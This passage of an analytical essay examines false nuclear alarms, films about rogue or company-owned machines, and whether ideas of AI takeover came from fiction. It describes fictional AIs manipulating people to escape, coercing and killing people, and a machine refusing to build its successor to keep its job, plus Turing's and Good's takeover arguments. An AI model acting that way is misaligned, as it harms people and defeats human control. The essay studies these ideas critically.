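False warnings were a real danger, not an invention of film-makers. In 1960, more than three years before *Dr. Strangelove* opened, a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and generated a report of a missile attack, which its operators quickly recognised as false.

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a Soviet attack of 1,400 missiles, according to a later posting by the National Security Archive. Ten fighters took off, as did the airborne command post from which the president would direct a nuclear war, though the president was not aboard. Missile crews went to their highest alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. Six minutes later, leaders decided against retaliation because satellite data had not confirmed any missiles.

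The attack was a simulation, much like the first crisis in *WarGames*. Software for testing NORAD's computers had somehow passed into the live warning display. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake, which the National Security Archive calls a distortion. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. After the false warning appeared, the rest of the system worked as its designers had intended. According to a memorandum to President Jimmy Carter, which the Archive has also published, the system automatically sent such warnings to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain.

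The most famous detail of that day is doubtful. The former defence secretary Robert Gates wrote in his memoirs that Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, took a call at three in the morning and was a minute from ringing the president when he learned it was a false alarm. Gates heard the story from Brzezinski, and researchers have since questioned it. The Soviet reaction is better documented. Leonid Brezhnev wrote privately to Carter that the incident was "fraught with a tremendous danger".

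The alarms of June 1980 had a smaller cause, a faulty circuit. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation’s Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) reported on them to the Senate's armed services committee. NORAD tested its lines to other command posts by constantly sending filler messages in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in place of the missile counts. Early on 3 June, the circuit began randomly replacing some of the zeros with twos.

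At the Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, a display showed two submarine-launched missiles, and more 18 seconds later. Staff telephoned NORAD, where nobody could see any missiles, because NORAD had no display of what it was sending to the other posts. The duty controller had the bomber crews start their engines. Within minutes, officers at all the command posts concluded that the warning was false, because the satellites and radars had detected nothing, the missile counts did not change as they would in a real attack, and different posts were receiving different counts.

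Three days later, engineers ran the equipment in the same configuration to find the fault, which was in a 46-cent circuit. They reproduced the error, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

### Petrov's five missiles

The Soviet false alarm came on 26 September 1983, less than four months after *WarGames* opened. This time the sensors were at fault. Satellites indicated that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty in a bunker outside Moscow, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He also knew that the satellite system was new, and ground radar showed nothing. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had misidentified sunlight reflected from high clouds as the flames of rocket engines.

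The mistake was more dangerous because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner earlier that month, on 1 September, killing 269 people. Petrov could not have fired anything himself, and his commanders might have reached the same conclusion without him. But he had only minutes to advise them, and the computer had rated its warning at the highest level of reliability.

### How much the people were doing

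American officials took the alarms of 1979 and 1980 as evidence that the safeguards worked. Hart and Goldwater denied that the June alarms had brought the country close to nuclear war. They accepted that the military depended on computers, but wrote that "we are not controlled by them", because trained people judged the data at every step. According to Time, Harold Brown, the defence secretary, told Carter that the automated parts of the system might mislead people again, but that there was "no chance" anyone would take an irreversible action based on ambiguous computer information.

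Others were less comfortable, including the GAO, which audits the government for Congress. In 1985 it testified that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Its 1981 report *NORAD’s Missile Warning System* had blamed poor management and an attempt to adapt inadequate computers to the job. The National Security Archive also cites Scott Sagan, a Stanford professor who thinks the same false alarms could have turned out worse during a political crisis or a Soviet missile test. Both camps credit people with stopping the alarms, but they disagree about how far people can be relied on to do it again.

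Hart and Goldwater report that in 1979 and the first half of 1980, the command posts held 147 conferences, or about two a week, to assess detections that might have threatened North America. Suppose a machine with authority to retaliate had replaced the officers and judged each case correctly 99.9% of the time. Over those eighteen months, it would have had about a 14% chance of starting a nuclear war. The accuracy figure is invented, and many of the 147 cases may have been easy to dismiss, but such a machine would be dangerous even if it had no desires of its own.

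The argument on the other side is that officers might fail to respond to a real attack. Hart and Goldwater noticed an air of confusion after the officers had decided that the June warning was false, and wondered whether they could have dealt with a real attack that began with stray data. Missiles from Soviet submarines could arrive in less than the half-hour that land-based ones needed. Fear of such a failure leads the officials in *WarGames* to install their computer.

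### Reagan's question

*WarGames* opened on 3 June 1983, and President Reagan watched it at Camp David the next evening. Fred Kaplan writes in *Dark Territory*, his history of cyber war, that at a White House meeting about nuclear missiles and arms talks the following Wednesday, Reagan put down his notes and described the plot in detail. He asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?" Vessey returned a week later and told him that "the problem is much worse than you think". On 17 September 1984, Reagan signed NSDD-145, a directive on computer security.

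The film's writers, Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes, had already asked much the same question because they doubted that a boy could reach a military computer by telephone. They consulted Willis Ware, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the air force. Ware had helped to design NORAD's software and had warned about the security of computer networks as early as 1967. He told them that NORAD's computer was meant to be closed to outside lines, but that some officers left a connection open so they could work from home at weekends.

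The released text of NSDD-145, *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), is about break-ins and eavesdropping. It warns that foreign nations already exploit electronic systems and that terrorists and criminals could too. It sets up committees to protect government computers and makes the director of the National Security Agency responsible for much of the work. It does not mention false alarms or letting a computer decide when to launch weapons.

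Kaplan's account of the film's influence is plausible. He based it on interviews with participants and documents in the Reagan Library, as he explains in a *New York Times* article quoted in The Loop's *‘WarGames’ and cybersecurity’s debt to a hollywood hack* (2016). An early draft of the directive, *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), offers a partial check. A CIA routing sheet attached to it records that a working group first met on 29 August 1983, twelve weeks after Reagan's question, to rewrite a 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications. The sheet does not mention the film, and officials might have updated the old directive anyway. But it describes the inclusion of computers as a significant change of scope, and Reagan had asked about computers.

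It is not certain which danger in *WarGames* Reagan had in mind. *Dark Territory* quotes him only as asking, "Could something like this really happen?" Kaplan adds in his own voice that this meant breaking into sensitive computers, whereas New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* attributes both the question and that explanation to Reagan. He may have been asking about the whole plot, including the computer that tries to launch missiles. The resulting policy was aimed at hackers. Break-ins are a danger from people who misuse machines, so the government took one literal reading of the film seriously, but not the one about AI.

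### What Cameron says *The Terminator* is about

James Cameron, who directed *The Terminator*, has supported both the social and the literal reading. He traces the film to a nightmare he had while ill with a fever in Rome, of a metal skeleton coming out of a fire. That explains the image but not what he meant by it. In Rebecca Keegan's biography *The Futurist* (2009), he said the Terminator films were not really about machines wiping out the human race but about people losing their humanity and becoming like machines, which allows them to brutalise one another. He gave the police as an example. This is close to Sontag's fear that a person could become a machine.

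His more recent statements are about real machines. In 2023 he told CTV News that he had warned people in 1984 and they had not listened, and he called the use of AI in weapons the biggest danger. In an August 2025 interview with *Rolling Stone*, he said that a Terminator-style apocalypse was still possible if people combined AI with weapons systems, including nuclear ones. He worried that decisions in a future war might come so fast that only a superintelligence could keep up, and that commanders would then be tempted to hand them over. He hoped a human would stay involved, but added that humans are fallible and had already come close to nuclear war by mistake. Cameron is not hostile to AI in general, since he joined the board of Stability AI, a company known for its image generator, in 2024.

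All these statements come at least 25 years after the film, and the recent ones follow the arrival of capable chatbots, which gave interviewers a reason to ask him about Skynet. They are therefore weak evidence of what he intended in 1984. The film itself can support both readings. His 2025 warning is closer to the trouble at NORAD than to his own film. It concerns commanders who have too little time to check a computer's output, a danger that would exist even if the computer were not trying to exterminate anybody.

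### Faulty warnings and machines with aims

The false alarms strongly support one literal claim in these films, that it is dangerous to let a machine decide when to use nuclear weapons. Warning systems in both countries reported attacks that were not happening, for reasons their designers had not foreseen. If either country had connected its warning system directly to its missiles, a stray test program or a patch of sunlit cloud could have started a war. *Dr. Strangelove* and the first half of *WarGames* depend only on this kind of failure, in which machines follow instructions in circumstances that nobody planned for.

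Colossus and Skynet also assume that a machine could pursue an aim of its own and act against people who tried to stop it. The alarms of 1979 to 1983 are not evidence for or against this, because the warning computers did not plan or pursue goals, and only systems that do could test the claim. The circuit that turned zeros into twos was not trying to deceive anyone, and it could do nothing when the officers at the command posts disbelieved it.

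## Films about machines owned by companies

The computers in *WarGames* and *Colossus* belong to governments. In many other films, a company makes or commands the dangerous machine, and critics usually read these films as stories about business. Critics often merge three claims in this economic reading. The machine may stand for the exploited worker, for the company, or for whatever takes the worker's job.

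The claims differ in who has reason to be afraid. Suppose a hotel buys a robot porter. If the robot stands for an exploited worker, the owner should be afraid, because it may revolt. If it stands for the company, the guests and staff should be afraid, because it will carry out the owner's orders at their expense. If it stands for a replacement, the human porter has the most to fear, and he loses his job even if the robot never misbehaves. *R.U.R.* contains all of these fears, but most films lean towards one.

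### The resort that stayed open

In Michael Crichton's *Westworld* (1973), a corporation called Delos runs a resort where guests pay $1,000 a day to live among androids in imitations of the Old West, medieval Europe and ancient Rome. Guests can shoot the androids or have sex with them, and staff clear away the damage at night. The androids start breaking down more often, and the technicians cannot explain why. A robotic rattlesnake bites a guest. In Medieval World, an android servant classed as a sex model turns down a guest. The managers keep the resort open, and the androids begin killing people.

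That decision is the best evidence for an economic reading, and Crichton himself drew attention to it. In *Reflections Of A New Designer*, a 1985 interview in Compute! magazine, he complained that everyone remembered the robot gunslinger who runs amok, when he thought the film "was as much about that decision as anything". He also said that technology was not an enemy attacking people from outside, and he blamed dangerous machines on the people who designed them badly. This is better testimony than most of what we have from the makers of *Body Snatchers*, because he refers to a specific scene and was speaking only twelve years after the film. But his criticism is of careless managers, and he had other interests too. Film Stories' *Westworld* reports that he was fascinated by the blurring of people and machines, which he saw in Disneyland's lifelike figures and in astronauts "being trained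 to be machines".

The 2016 essay *Westworld: Ideology, Simulation, Spectacle* compares the park with Marx's account of commodities, in which a buyer sees a product and its price but not the labour behind it. Staff in a control room beneath the park direct the androids and remove the waste, while the guests see only the show.

The androids are harder to interpret as exploited workers. They do service work and the guests abuse them, so their violence looks like revenge. But they never complain or ask for anything, and the technicians compare the breakdowns to an infectious disease, so a critic who wants to see a workers' revolt has to supply the motive. The television series that began in 2016 supplied one by letting some of the androids remember what guests had done to them.

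### The order in *Alien*

In Ridley Scott's *Alien* (1979), the crew of a commercial towing ship, the *Nostromo*, wake early from hibernation because their employer has changed the ship's course. The two engineers, Parker and Brett, are already arguing for full shares of the bonus. Ash, the science officer, tells them that their contract requires them to investigate a signal from a nearby planet or lose their pay. The crew bring back a creature that kills them one at a time. The warrant officer, Ripley, then finds the company's instructions in the ship's computer, Mother. As quoted by Fanbase Press, they make the return of the organism "priority one" and end with "Crew expendable." When Ripley confronts Ash, he tries to kill her, and he turns out to be an android.

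No representative of the company appears on screen in *Alien*. Martin (2020), in *The Inhuman Violence of Capitalism in Alien*, argues that the android, the computer and the creature take its place and embody the ruthless, unfeeling servants such an employer would like to have. He adds that the creature is also a pawn, because the company hopes to use it as a weapon.

Martin's argument is strongest for Ash, who does what the company wants throughout. It is weaker for the creature, which takes no orders and, as Martin accepts, only happens to benefit from the company's choices. There is also a hint of the replacement claim when the captain mentions that the company swapped his usual science officer for Ash two days before departure. An android has taken a man's job, but even the engineers, who constantly talk about money, never worry that one will take theirs.

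A story about a killer machine need not be about AI risk. In *Alien*, for example, the android Ash kills for the company that owns him, and the fault lies in the company's orders.

### A policeman as company property

Paul Verhoeven's *RoboCop* (1987) is unusual because it fits all three claims. A conglomerate, Omni Consumer Products (OCP), has taken over Detroit's police. Reactor's article *RoboCop* describes a boardroom scene in which the executive Dick Jones boasts of gambling in markets "traditionally regarded as non-profit", including hospitals and prisons. He then demonstrates ED-209, an armed police robot, which malfunctions and shoots a junior executive dead. Jones calls this a glitch, and the company's president says he is disappointed.

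Bob Morton, a rival executive, takes the chance to offer his own product. He builds it from the body of Murphy, a policeman whom a gang has tortured and shot. Murphy had signed a release form when he joined the force, as Codell (1989) points out in *Robocop*. Morton's team cuts off the one arm the doctors had saved and tries to erase Murphy's memory. When Murphy's former partner asks about his name, Morton tells her he has none because "he's a product".

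Murphy is therefore almost literally an exploited worker, since his employer owns his body. ED-209 is more like the company itself, and Codell sees the jutting forms of OCP's headquarters repeated in its shape. Both machines are also meant to replace human police. Guernica notes that Morton develops RoboCop partly because human officers cost too much, and the officers eventually vote to strike. To a striking officer, RoboCop is both a colleague whom the company has exploited and a machine that could break the strike.

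The ending makes the film's politics less radical than this suggests. OCP has secretly programmed RoboCop never to attack its employees, so he cannot attack Jones, who has been working with the gang. The president then fires Jones, which allows RoboCop to shoot him. Codell observes that this restores the corporate order, with the president untainted and Murphy still on the staff.

### Replicants as slaves

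Ridley Scott's *Blade Runner* (1982) best supports the exploited-worker claim. The Tyrell Corporation manufactures replicants, artificial people who do dangerous work on other planets. After a revolt there, the authorities ban replicants from Earth and have policemen kill any who come. Roy Batty leads a small group to Earth anyway, because the makers gave replicants a four-year lifespan and he wants to live longer.

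Many critics see this as a story about slavery. TRT World compares it with the Haitian Revolution of 1791 and a revolt of Muslim slaves in Brazil in 1835. The Stranger also calls it a slave revolt, in which the slaves ask for more life, another kind of freedom. The Conversation quotes publicity from the 1950s that had already connected robots with slaves, promising Americans personal robots by 1965 under the slogan "slavery will be back".

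In *Will AI Remember the Days of Slavery?*, an essay in e-flux journal, Mudede (2024) thinks the film suppresses this history. He contrasts Batty's dying speech, about wonders he has seen in space, with a maimed slave in Voltaire's *Candide* who says that his injuries are the price of Europe's sugar. The contrast is good, but Mudede overlooks a line from the same scene, when Batty tells the policeman Deckard, who is hanging from a roof, that to be a slave is to live in fear. The film does name slavery, but unlike Voltaire it leaves out the comfortable people who benefit from it.

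The replicants are also all white. According to Mika (2020), in *Versklavte Replikanten und die Konstruktion von »Whiteness« in Blade Runner*, critics have objected to this because the film repeatedly refers to African American history and slave narratives. Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, who study portrayals of AI, see a wider pattern of white machines. Dihal suggests, in an article from the University of Cambridge, that white culture cannot imagine superior beings who look like the races it has treated as inferior. She may be right, but Hollywood gave most leading roles to white actors in 1982, so the replicants would probably have been white anyway. *Ex Machina*, one of the article's examples, fits the pattern poorly because at least three of its seven humanoid robots are not white.

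A viewer who takes *Blade Runner* literally, as a warning about AI, will notice that the replicants die young by design. Their designers expected them to develop emotions after a few years and limited their lifespan as a safety measure. The replicants revolt because of this limit, and Batty kills Tyrell when he learns that nobody can undo it.

### Wives, prisoners and a doll

The Conversation's *Westworld at 50* observes that *The Stepford Wives* (1975) took the idea of robots as sexual playthings further. The men of a Connecticut suburb kill their wives and replace them with robots who enjoy housework and never disagree. The robots frighten the viewer by working so well, rather than by revolting. The film is a clear example of the replacement claim, except that the wives' work was unpaid. The husbands own the machines, and several of them work for technology firms, but they want power at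 home more than profit.

Men usually build the artificial women, as they build most artificial minds on screen. *Who Makes AI?* (Cave, Dihal and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 142 influential films released between 1920 and 2020. Of these, 86 showed AI researchers, and nine of the 116 researchers were women. *Ex Machina* (2014) is one of the paper's examples of a man playing Frankenstein.

In *Ex Machina*, Nathan owns the world's leading search engine. He brings an employee, Caleb, to his remote house to judge whether Ava, a robot he keeps behind glass, has a mind. Nathan stores earlier models in his wardrobes, and another, Kyoko, serves his meals and sleeps with him but cannot speak. He intends to wipe Ava's memory and build an improved version. He explains that he made her mind from his customers' searches and her facial expressions from phone cameras he had secretly switched on, so the public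 unknowingly supplied the material for his product.

These details support reading Ava as a woman whom a man treats as property, and her killing of Nathan as an escape. It is harder to explain on that reading why she leaves Caleb locked in the house after he helps her. Nathan has already said that the real test was whether Ava could use Caleb to get out, and that he gave her escape as a goal. On this account, she leaves Caleb behind because she needs nothing more from him.

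In *M3GAN* (2022), the machine replaces a parent. Gemma, an engineer at a toy company, has to look after her orphaned niece, Cady, and doesn't know how. She builds a robot doll and tells it to protect Cady from physical and emotional harm. The doll reads to Cady, comforts her and reminds her to flush the toilet while Gemma works. It also kills a dog and a neighbour. When the company gets in its way, it kills Gemma's boss, who had been rushing to sell the doll before a competitor could copy it.

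In Marketplace's *Why AI is Hollywood’s favorite monster* (2024), the journalist Shira Ovide relays the idea that AI resembles villains such as Hannibal Lecter because nobody can explain what it does. That description fits the malfunctioning androids of *Westworld* better than M3GAN, whose reasons are simple. Gemma told it to prevent harm but did not say what it must never do in the process. The economic reading is about why Gemma wanted such a doll and why her employer was in a hurry, but neither fact is needed to explain why M3GAN kills the dog.

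### People as the resource

In *The Matrix* (1999), machines that no company controls have taken over the earth. They grow human beings in pods to draw energy from their bodies, and keep them quiet with a shared simulation of life in 1999. Morpheus, who wakes the hero, Neo, holds up a battery to explain how the machines use people.

Baker (2024), in *Uncertainties and ambivalence surrounding AI*, discusses *The Matrix* as a story of AI threatening humanity's existence and of people losing their grip on reality. An economic reading begins with Neo's job as a programmer at a large software firm, where his boss tells him to be at his desk on time or find other work. In both the office cubicle and the pod, a system gets what it needs from him. The machines are closer to the company than to the worker, and can stand for an economy that lives off people and keeps them entertained.

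The details are implausible if taken literally. A body gives out less energy than its food contains, so the machines would get more energy by burning the food. As with *Godzilla*, this makes the film less credible as a forecast but doesn't change its social meaning.

In "The Second Renaissance", a prequel to *The Matrix* in the animated collection *The Animatrix* (2003), the machines begin as servants, and the first to rebel kills an owner who is about to scrap it. Its name, B1-66ER, almost certainly alludes to Bigger Thomas, the Black protagonist of Richard Wright's novel *Native Son*. The machines in this series are first slaves and then masters, so "the machine" does not stand for the same thing throughout.

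### Where are the factory robots?

Motherboard's *We're Scared of Robots Because We're Scared of Humans* claims that stories of robot revolt express a hidden fear that the people capitalism exploits will rise up. Mudede shares much of this politics but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about the films, that they hide the economic fear.

Mudede distinguishes between machines that serve consumers, machines that serve armies, and machines that produce and deliver goods. Only the last kind exists mainly to cut labour costs, and he says it is almost absent from science fiction cinema. His recent example is *The Creator* (2023), in which robots begin as household servants that cook, clean and walk dogs, and later fight the American military. He asks where the capitalists' own robots have gone. He thinks audiences end up worrying about their souls when they should worry about their wages, and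 he calls this anxiety a "hallucination", a term borrowed from AI research.

In an earlier article for The Stranger, Mudede explained the distinction using the economist Joseph Schumpeter's list of the kinds of innovation that keep a capitalist economy growing. A robot vacuum cleaner is a new product that makes money by creating a new want, while an automated checkout is a new method of production that makes money by replacing a cashier. He thought a film about factory robots rebelling would be too close to the truth. He conceded that the real villains of *The Creator* are human.

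Mudede allows one exception, Alex Rivera's *Sleep Dealer* (2008), in which Mexican workers plug their bodies into a network to operate robots on the other side of a closed American border. *RoboCop* is probably another, since the company in that film is trying to replace workers who go on strike. But *RoboCop* also supports part of his case, because its main factory is a derelict steel mill where a gang makes cocaine. *The Terminator* supports his case more strongly. Sarah and Kyle make their last stand in an automated factory, where Kyle switches on the robot arms to confuse the Terminator's sensors. The machines that put people out of work are only part of the setting, and even help the heroes, while the threat comes from the soldier robot.

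The needs of the plot could also explain why films favour robot soldiers and household robots. A thriller needs a machine that can reach its victims, and a robot arm bolted to the floor can't, so film-makers would prefer mobile robots even if nobody were hiding anything. Mudede's distinction is also less clear than it looks, because household robots could put paid cooks, cleaners and chauffeurs out of work. *The Creator* doesn't show what happened to these workers.

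Mudede's objection nonetheless shows that the usual economic reading confuses the fear of a bad employer with the fear of having no employer. *Alien* openly expresses the fear of an employer that underpays its workers and then sacrifices their lives, but it has almost nothing about the fear of unemployment. The other films also often show bad employers and rarely show unemployment. A critic can therefore be right that films about killer machines express a fear of companies, and Mudede can also be right that they neglect the fear of automation. He does not test whether viewers actually have this fear of automation and lose sight of it at the cinema.

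### Three recent films

Rogue machines still had several kinds of owner in the films of 2025 and 2026. In *Companion* (2025), Josh rents a robot girlfriend, Iris, who believes she is human. He removes her safety limits and sets her up to kill a rich acquaintance whose money he wants. The film is perceptive about ownership, since Josh can set Iris's intelligence with a slider on his phone, but it blames the customer and is too easy on the company. The company's safeguards worked until Josh disabled them, and nobody is held responsible for selling a devoted partner by subscription.

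*Tron: Ares* (2025) blames a company, or at least one of its executives. Julian Dillinger offers the military soldiers that his firm can print from software, and he advertises them as expendable. Each one crumbles after 29 minutes, much sooner than the replicants, who live for four years. One soldier, Ares, disobeys him, and another, Athena, takes his order to succeed by any means necessary so seriously that she kills his mother. The film ends up blaming Dillinger's personal failings rather than the arms business, because a rival company with a kindly chief executive wants the same technology for good causes.

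In *Mercy* (2026), the state controls the AI. A Los Angeles court will execute a detective unless he convinces an AI judge within 90 minutes that he did not murder his wife. The court has already executed an innocent man because a police officer withheld evidence. The film portrays the judge rather favourably. By blaming the evidence, it avoids the more obvious objection that no court should give a defendant only 90 minutes to prove his innocence.

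### Why the greedy company needs a dangerous machine

| Film and machine | Claim it fits best | What the machine does to those who own or control it |
|---|---|---|
| *Westworld*: androids | Company, through its managers | Kill its customers |
| *The Stepford Wives*: wives | Replacement | Obey |
| *Alien*: Ash | Company | Obeys |
| *Blade Runner*: replicants | Exploited worker | Revolt |
| *RoboCop*: Murphy | Exploited worker and replacement | Obeys until he gets permission to shoot |
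| *RoboCop*: ED-209 | Company and replacement | Kills an executive by malfunction |
| *The Matrix*: machines | Company | Have already overthrown their makers |
| *Ex Machina*: Ava | Exploited worker, as a captive woman | Kills him |
| *M3GAN*: the doll | Replacement, for a parent | Kills the boss and attacks its maker |
| *Companion*: Iris | Exploited worker | Kills the man who rented her |
| *Tron: Ares*: Athena | Company | Follows an order and kills his mother |

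When the machine obeys its owner, someone who reads the film as a literal warning about AI has little to add to the economic reading. Ash and the Stepford wives are warnings about their owners, and a better-designed android would only have served those owners better. In most of the other films, the machine does something its owner did not want. A literal reader can then reply that the machine may still be dangerous, even if the company's motive explains why somebody built it or kept it running.

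The managers' choice in *Westworld* shows how the two explanations fit together. Suppose closing the resort for repairs would cost Delos $10 million, while staying open carries a 5% chance of a disaster that would cost the company $100 million and its guests and their families another $400 million. Delos stays open because its own expected loss from doing so is only $5 million, but it ought to close because the expected loss to everyone is $25 million. Delos will close only if the chance of disaster is above 10%, although closing makes sense for everyone together above 2%. The numbers are invented, but the gap between the thresholds appears whenever other people bear part of the loss. This is a real criticism of companies, and it depends on the androids being unsafe, because even greedy managers would hurt nobody by keeping the park open if there were no chance of disaster.

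Greed also does not explain why the androids are unsafe. Reactor's *The Questions Raised By 1973’s Westworld Made Its Revival Inevitable* (2016) recalls a line in which staff admit that machines built some of the more advanced robots and that people barely understand how these work. A public body or charity running the park would have understood them no better, though it might have closed the park sooner.

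Some critics treat killer machines as a danger only to the powerful. Mudede takes this view of *Eagle Eye* (2008), in which a military computer concludes that the American president's policies endanger the public and sets out to kill him and his colleagues. But the computer also endangers ordinary people, whether or not it is right about the president. It coerces them into helping, and when one man with no power over anybody refuses to go on, it kills him with a power line.

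The literal reply is also limited, because these plots, like Čapek's, are invented, so they aren't evidence about real machines. They can only show that blaming the company is compatible with blaming the machine. In *M3GAN*, a more patient boss might have delayed the launch long enough for someone to notice the missing dog. But a cooperative of well-meaning toymakers would have made the same doll if they had given it the same instruction and had no better way of checking what it would do.

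## Did the idea of AI risk come from fiction?

Teresa Heffernan, the literary scholar who explains fear of rogue AI as displacement, thinks the fear is based on fiction. In her view, the people who warn about superintelligent machines took the idea from stories, read the stories literally and never found evidence for it.

Heffernan's argument has five steps.

1. Alan Turing and I. J. Good, mathematicians who worked together at Bletchley Park during the Second World War, were the first people in the field to suggest that superintelligent machines might take over from humans. Both referred to fiction. Turing cited Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), and Good recommended taking science fiction seriously.
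2. Butler meant his argument about machines as a joke, but Turing took it literally.
3. Good and Marvin Minsky, a founder of the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Kubrick believed the scientists' predictions, and his computer HAL then became a model for AI researchers.
4. Transhumanists, who hope to overcome the limits of the body through technology, continued to read fiction literally. Wealthy donors later paid for institutes that made their ideas academically respectable.
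5. Climate scientists meanwhile gathered real evidence of environmental damage. People in the AI industry displace their responsibility for it onto rogue machines.

She concludes that the real danger is the industry's narrow idea of intelligence, which prizes speed, calculation and winning, and the spread of that idea to the rest of life. Most of her argument is historical, and the documents she relies on are available.

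### Butler's joke and Turing's prediction

In *Erewhon*, the people of an imaginary country have destroyed every machine invented in the previous 271 years. A scholar had convinced them that machines were evolving and would come to dominate them. They argued for several years about a mangle, a device with rollers that washerwomen used to wring out clothes, before condemning that too.

Some reviewers thought Butler was making fun of Charles Darwin. He denied it in the preface to the second edition and called the chapters an example of the "specious misuse of analogy". Heffernan infers that he considered the reasoning false, and his letters support her. In May 1872 he told Darwin that he had wanted to show how easy it was to make an absurd claim plausible, and that his target was a work of theology, Joseph Butler's *Analogy of Religion*. But he did not always treat the idea as a joke. In *Unconscious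 Memory* (1880), he recalled wondering why machines should not eventually become complicated enough to count as living. Whatever he believed, Butler was writing in the age of steam and could not have known what computers would do.

Turing certainly knew *Erewhon*. His mother wrote that he was especially fond of it in his late teens and that it possibly set him thinking about building an intelligent machine. Her account is better evidence of fiction's influence than the evidence Heffernan cites, which is the novel's entry in the bibliography of *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*.

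In that paper, Turing (1950) asks whether a machine could pass for a human in a written conversation. He answers nine objections and proposes building a simple "child machine" and educating it, partly through rewards and punishments. None of this depends on Butler. He barely discusses danger, except in answering the objection that thinking machines would be so dreadful that we should hope they are impossible. He replies that people who feel this way need consolation more than refutation. He also admits having no very convincing positive arguments for his views, and he calls two of his own analogies "recitations tending to produce belief".

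One remark in the paper did become important in later arguments about AI risk. Turing predicted that the teacher of a learning machine would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside it, because the machine changes some of its own rules as it learns. He contrasted this with ordinary calculation, in which the programmer tries to know the machine's state at every moment.

In a talk of about 1951, "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory", Alan Turing assumed for the sake of argument that intelligent machines were possible. He thought they would soon outstrip people, because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with each other. He said we should therefore expect them to take control at some stage, in the way that Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* describes.

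Turing gives brief reasons for expecting machines to become cleverer than people, but none for expecting cleverer machines to take control. He relies on Butler's novel instead of an argument for that second claim, so Heffernan's criticism is fair on this point. Later writers tried to supply the missing argument with instrumental convergence, which does not depend on Butler.

In a BBC broadcast of the same year, Turing raised a similar worry without mentioning fiction. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes his remark that even if the machines were kept subservient, for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments, people should feel greatly humbled. Turing said that pigs or rats might also overtake us, but that the danger from machines was much closer.

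Heffernan describes Turing as overly literal, but Turing may have been partly joking. His friend Robin Gandy remembered him reading passages of the 1950 paper aloud with a smile, and sometimes a giggle. Jack Copeland, who edited a collection of Turing's papers, called the predictions of machines taking control "comic-strip stuff". If Turing was teasing his audience, he was not reading Butler as naively as Heffernan thinks, and people who quote Turing as an early authority on AI risk should be more cautious.

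### What Good took from science fiction

Good made a version of his argument years before the paper that Heffernan quotes. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that people could set a good enough machine to design a better one, and an "explosion" would follow. He wrote that this might lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race, so the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people. The passage does not mention fiction. Muehlhauser (2012) includes it in a timeline of ideas about AI risk as an early statement of the need for machines with human-friendly goals.

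The better-known version is by Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It has three steps.

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
3. Those machines could design still better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

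The first such machine would therefore be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good found it curious that people so seldom made this point outside science fiction, which he said was sometimes worth taking seriously.

This last remark is Heffernan's evidence that Good's source was fiction. But Good makes it after his argument, and in it he credits science fiction writers with noticing something that others had neglected. He then uses a story as a philosopher uses a thought experiment, to look for a weakness in his reasoning. In the story, a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. Good treats this as a possible objection and answers that the machine could gradually improve itself instead.

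The argument has other weaknesses, which are unrelated to its origin. Even if a machine can design a better one, further improvements may get harder. If each improvement were half the size of the one before, the total would never reach twice the first improvement, however many machines followed. Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but nobody did. He said the machine had to be docile, but his argument gives no reason why it might not be.

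Good's paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, so it was not mainly a warning. In an extract from his book *Our Final Invention* (2013) published in Gizmodo, James Barrat points out that people who quote Good nearly always omit this sentence, and often the proviso about docility too. Barrat also reports that in 1998 Good suspected that "survival" should now read "extinction", because international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over. That reason is political and has no obvious source in novels.

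Heffernan's claim that ideas moved between fiction and research is better supported. Vernor Vinge, who did much to spread Good's argument in the 1990s, was a mathematician and a science fiction novelist. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he complained that Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequences. He wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. Readers can assess this analogy without knowing that Vinge wrote novels. One weakness is that it compares machines, which humans design, with humans, whom no animal designed.

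### What the scientists told Kubrick

Good's argument predates *2001*, so the film could not have been its source. In a note reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, Good says he based the paper on talks given in October 1962 and January 1963 and finished a first draft in April 1963. Kubrick and the novelist Arthur C. Clarke began work on their story in 1964, and the film came out in 1968.

Kubrick wanted HAL to be believable. In an interview published in 1970, he said most advanced computer theorists expected that a computer that was cleverer than people and learned from experience would develop emotions such as fear, love and hate. The interview, which Heffernan quotes, is good evidence that Kubrick meant *2001: A Space Odyssey* partly as a forecast.

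There is less evidence of what Good and Minsky told Kubrick. Clarke's novel names both men as the scientists who show, in its imagined 1980s, how neural networks can generate themselves, so that engineers can grow an artificial brain. This resembles Good's real prediction that the first ultraintelligent machine would probably contain vast artificial neural circuitry. In an interview in David Stork's *HAL's Legacy* (1997), Minsky recalled telling Kubrick that such a computer would probably have a lot of little black boxes inside. These records concern how HAL works and looks, and do not show that either scientist told Kubrick the computer would kill its crew.

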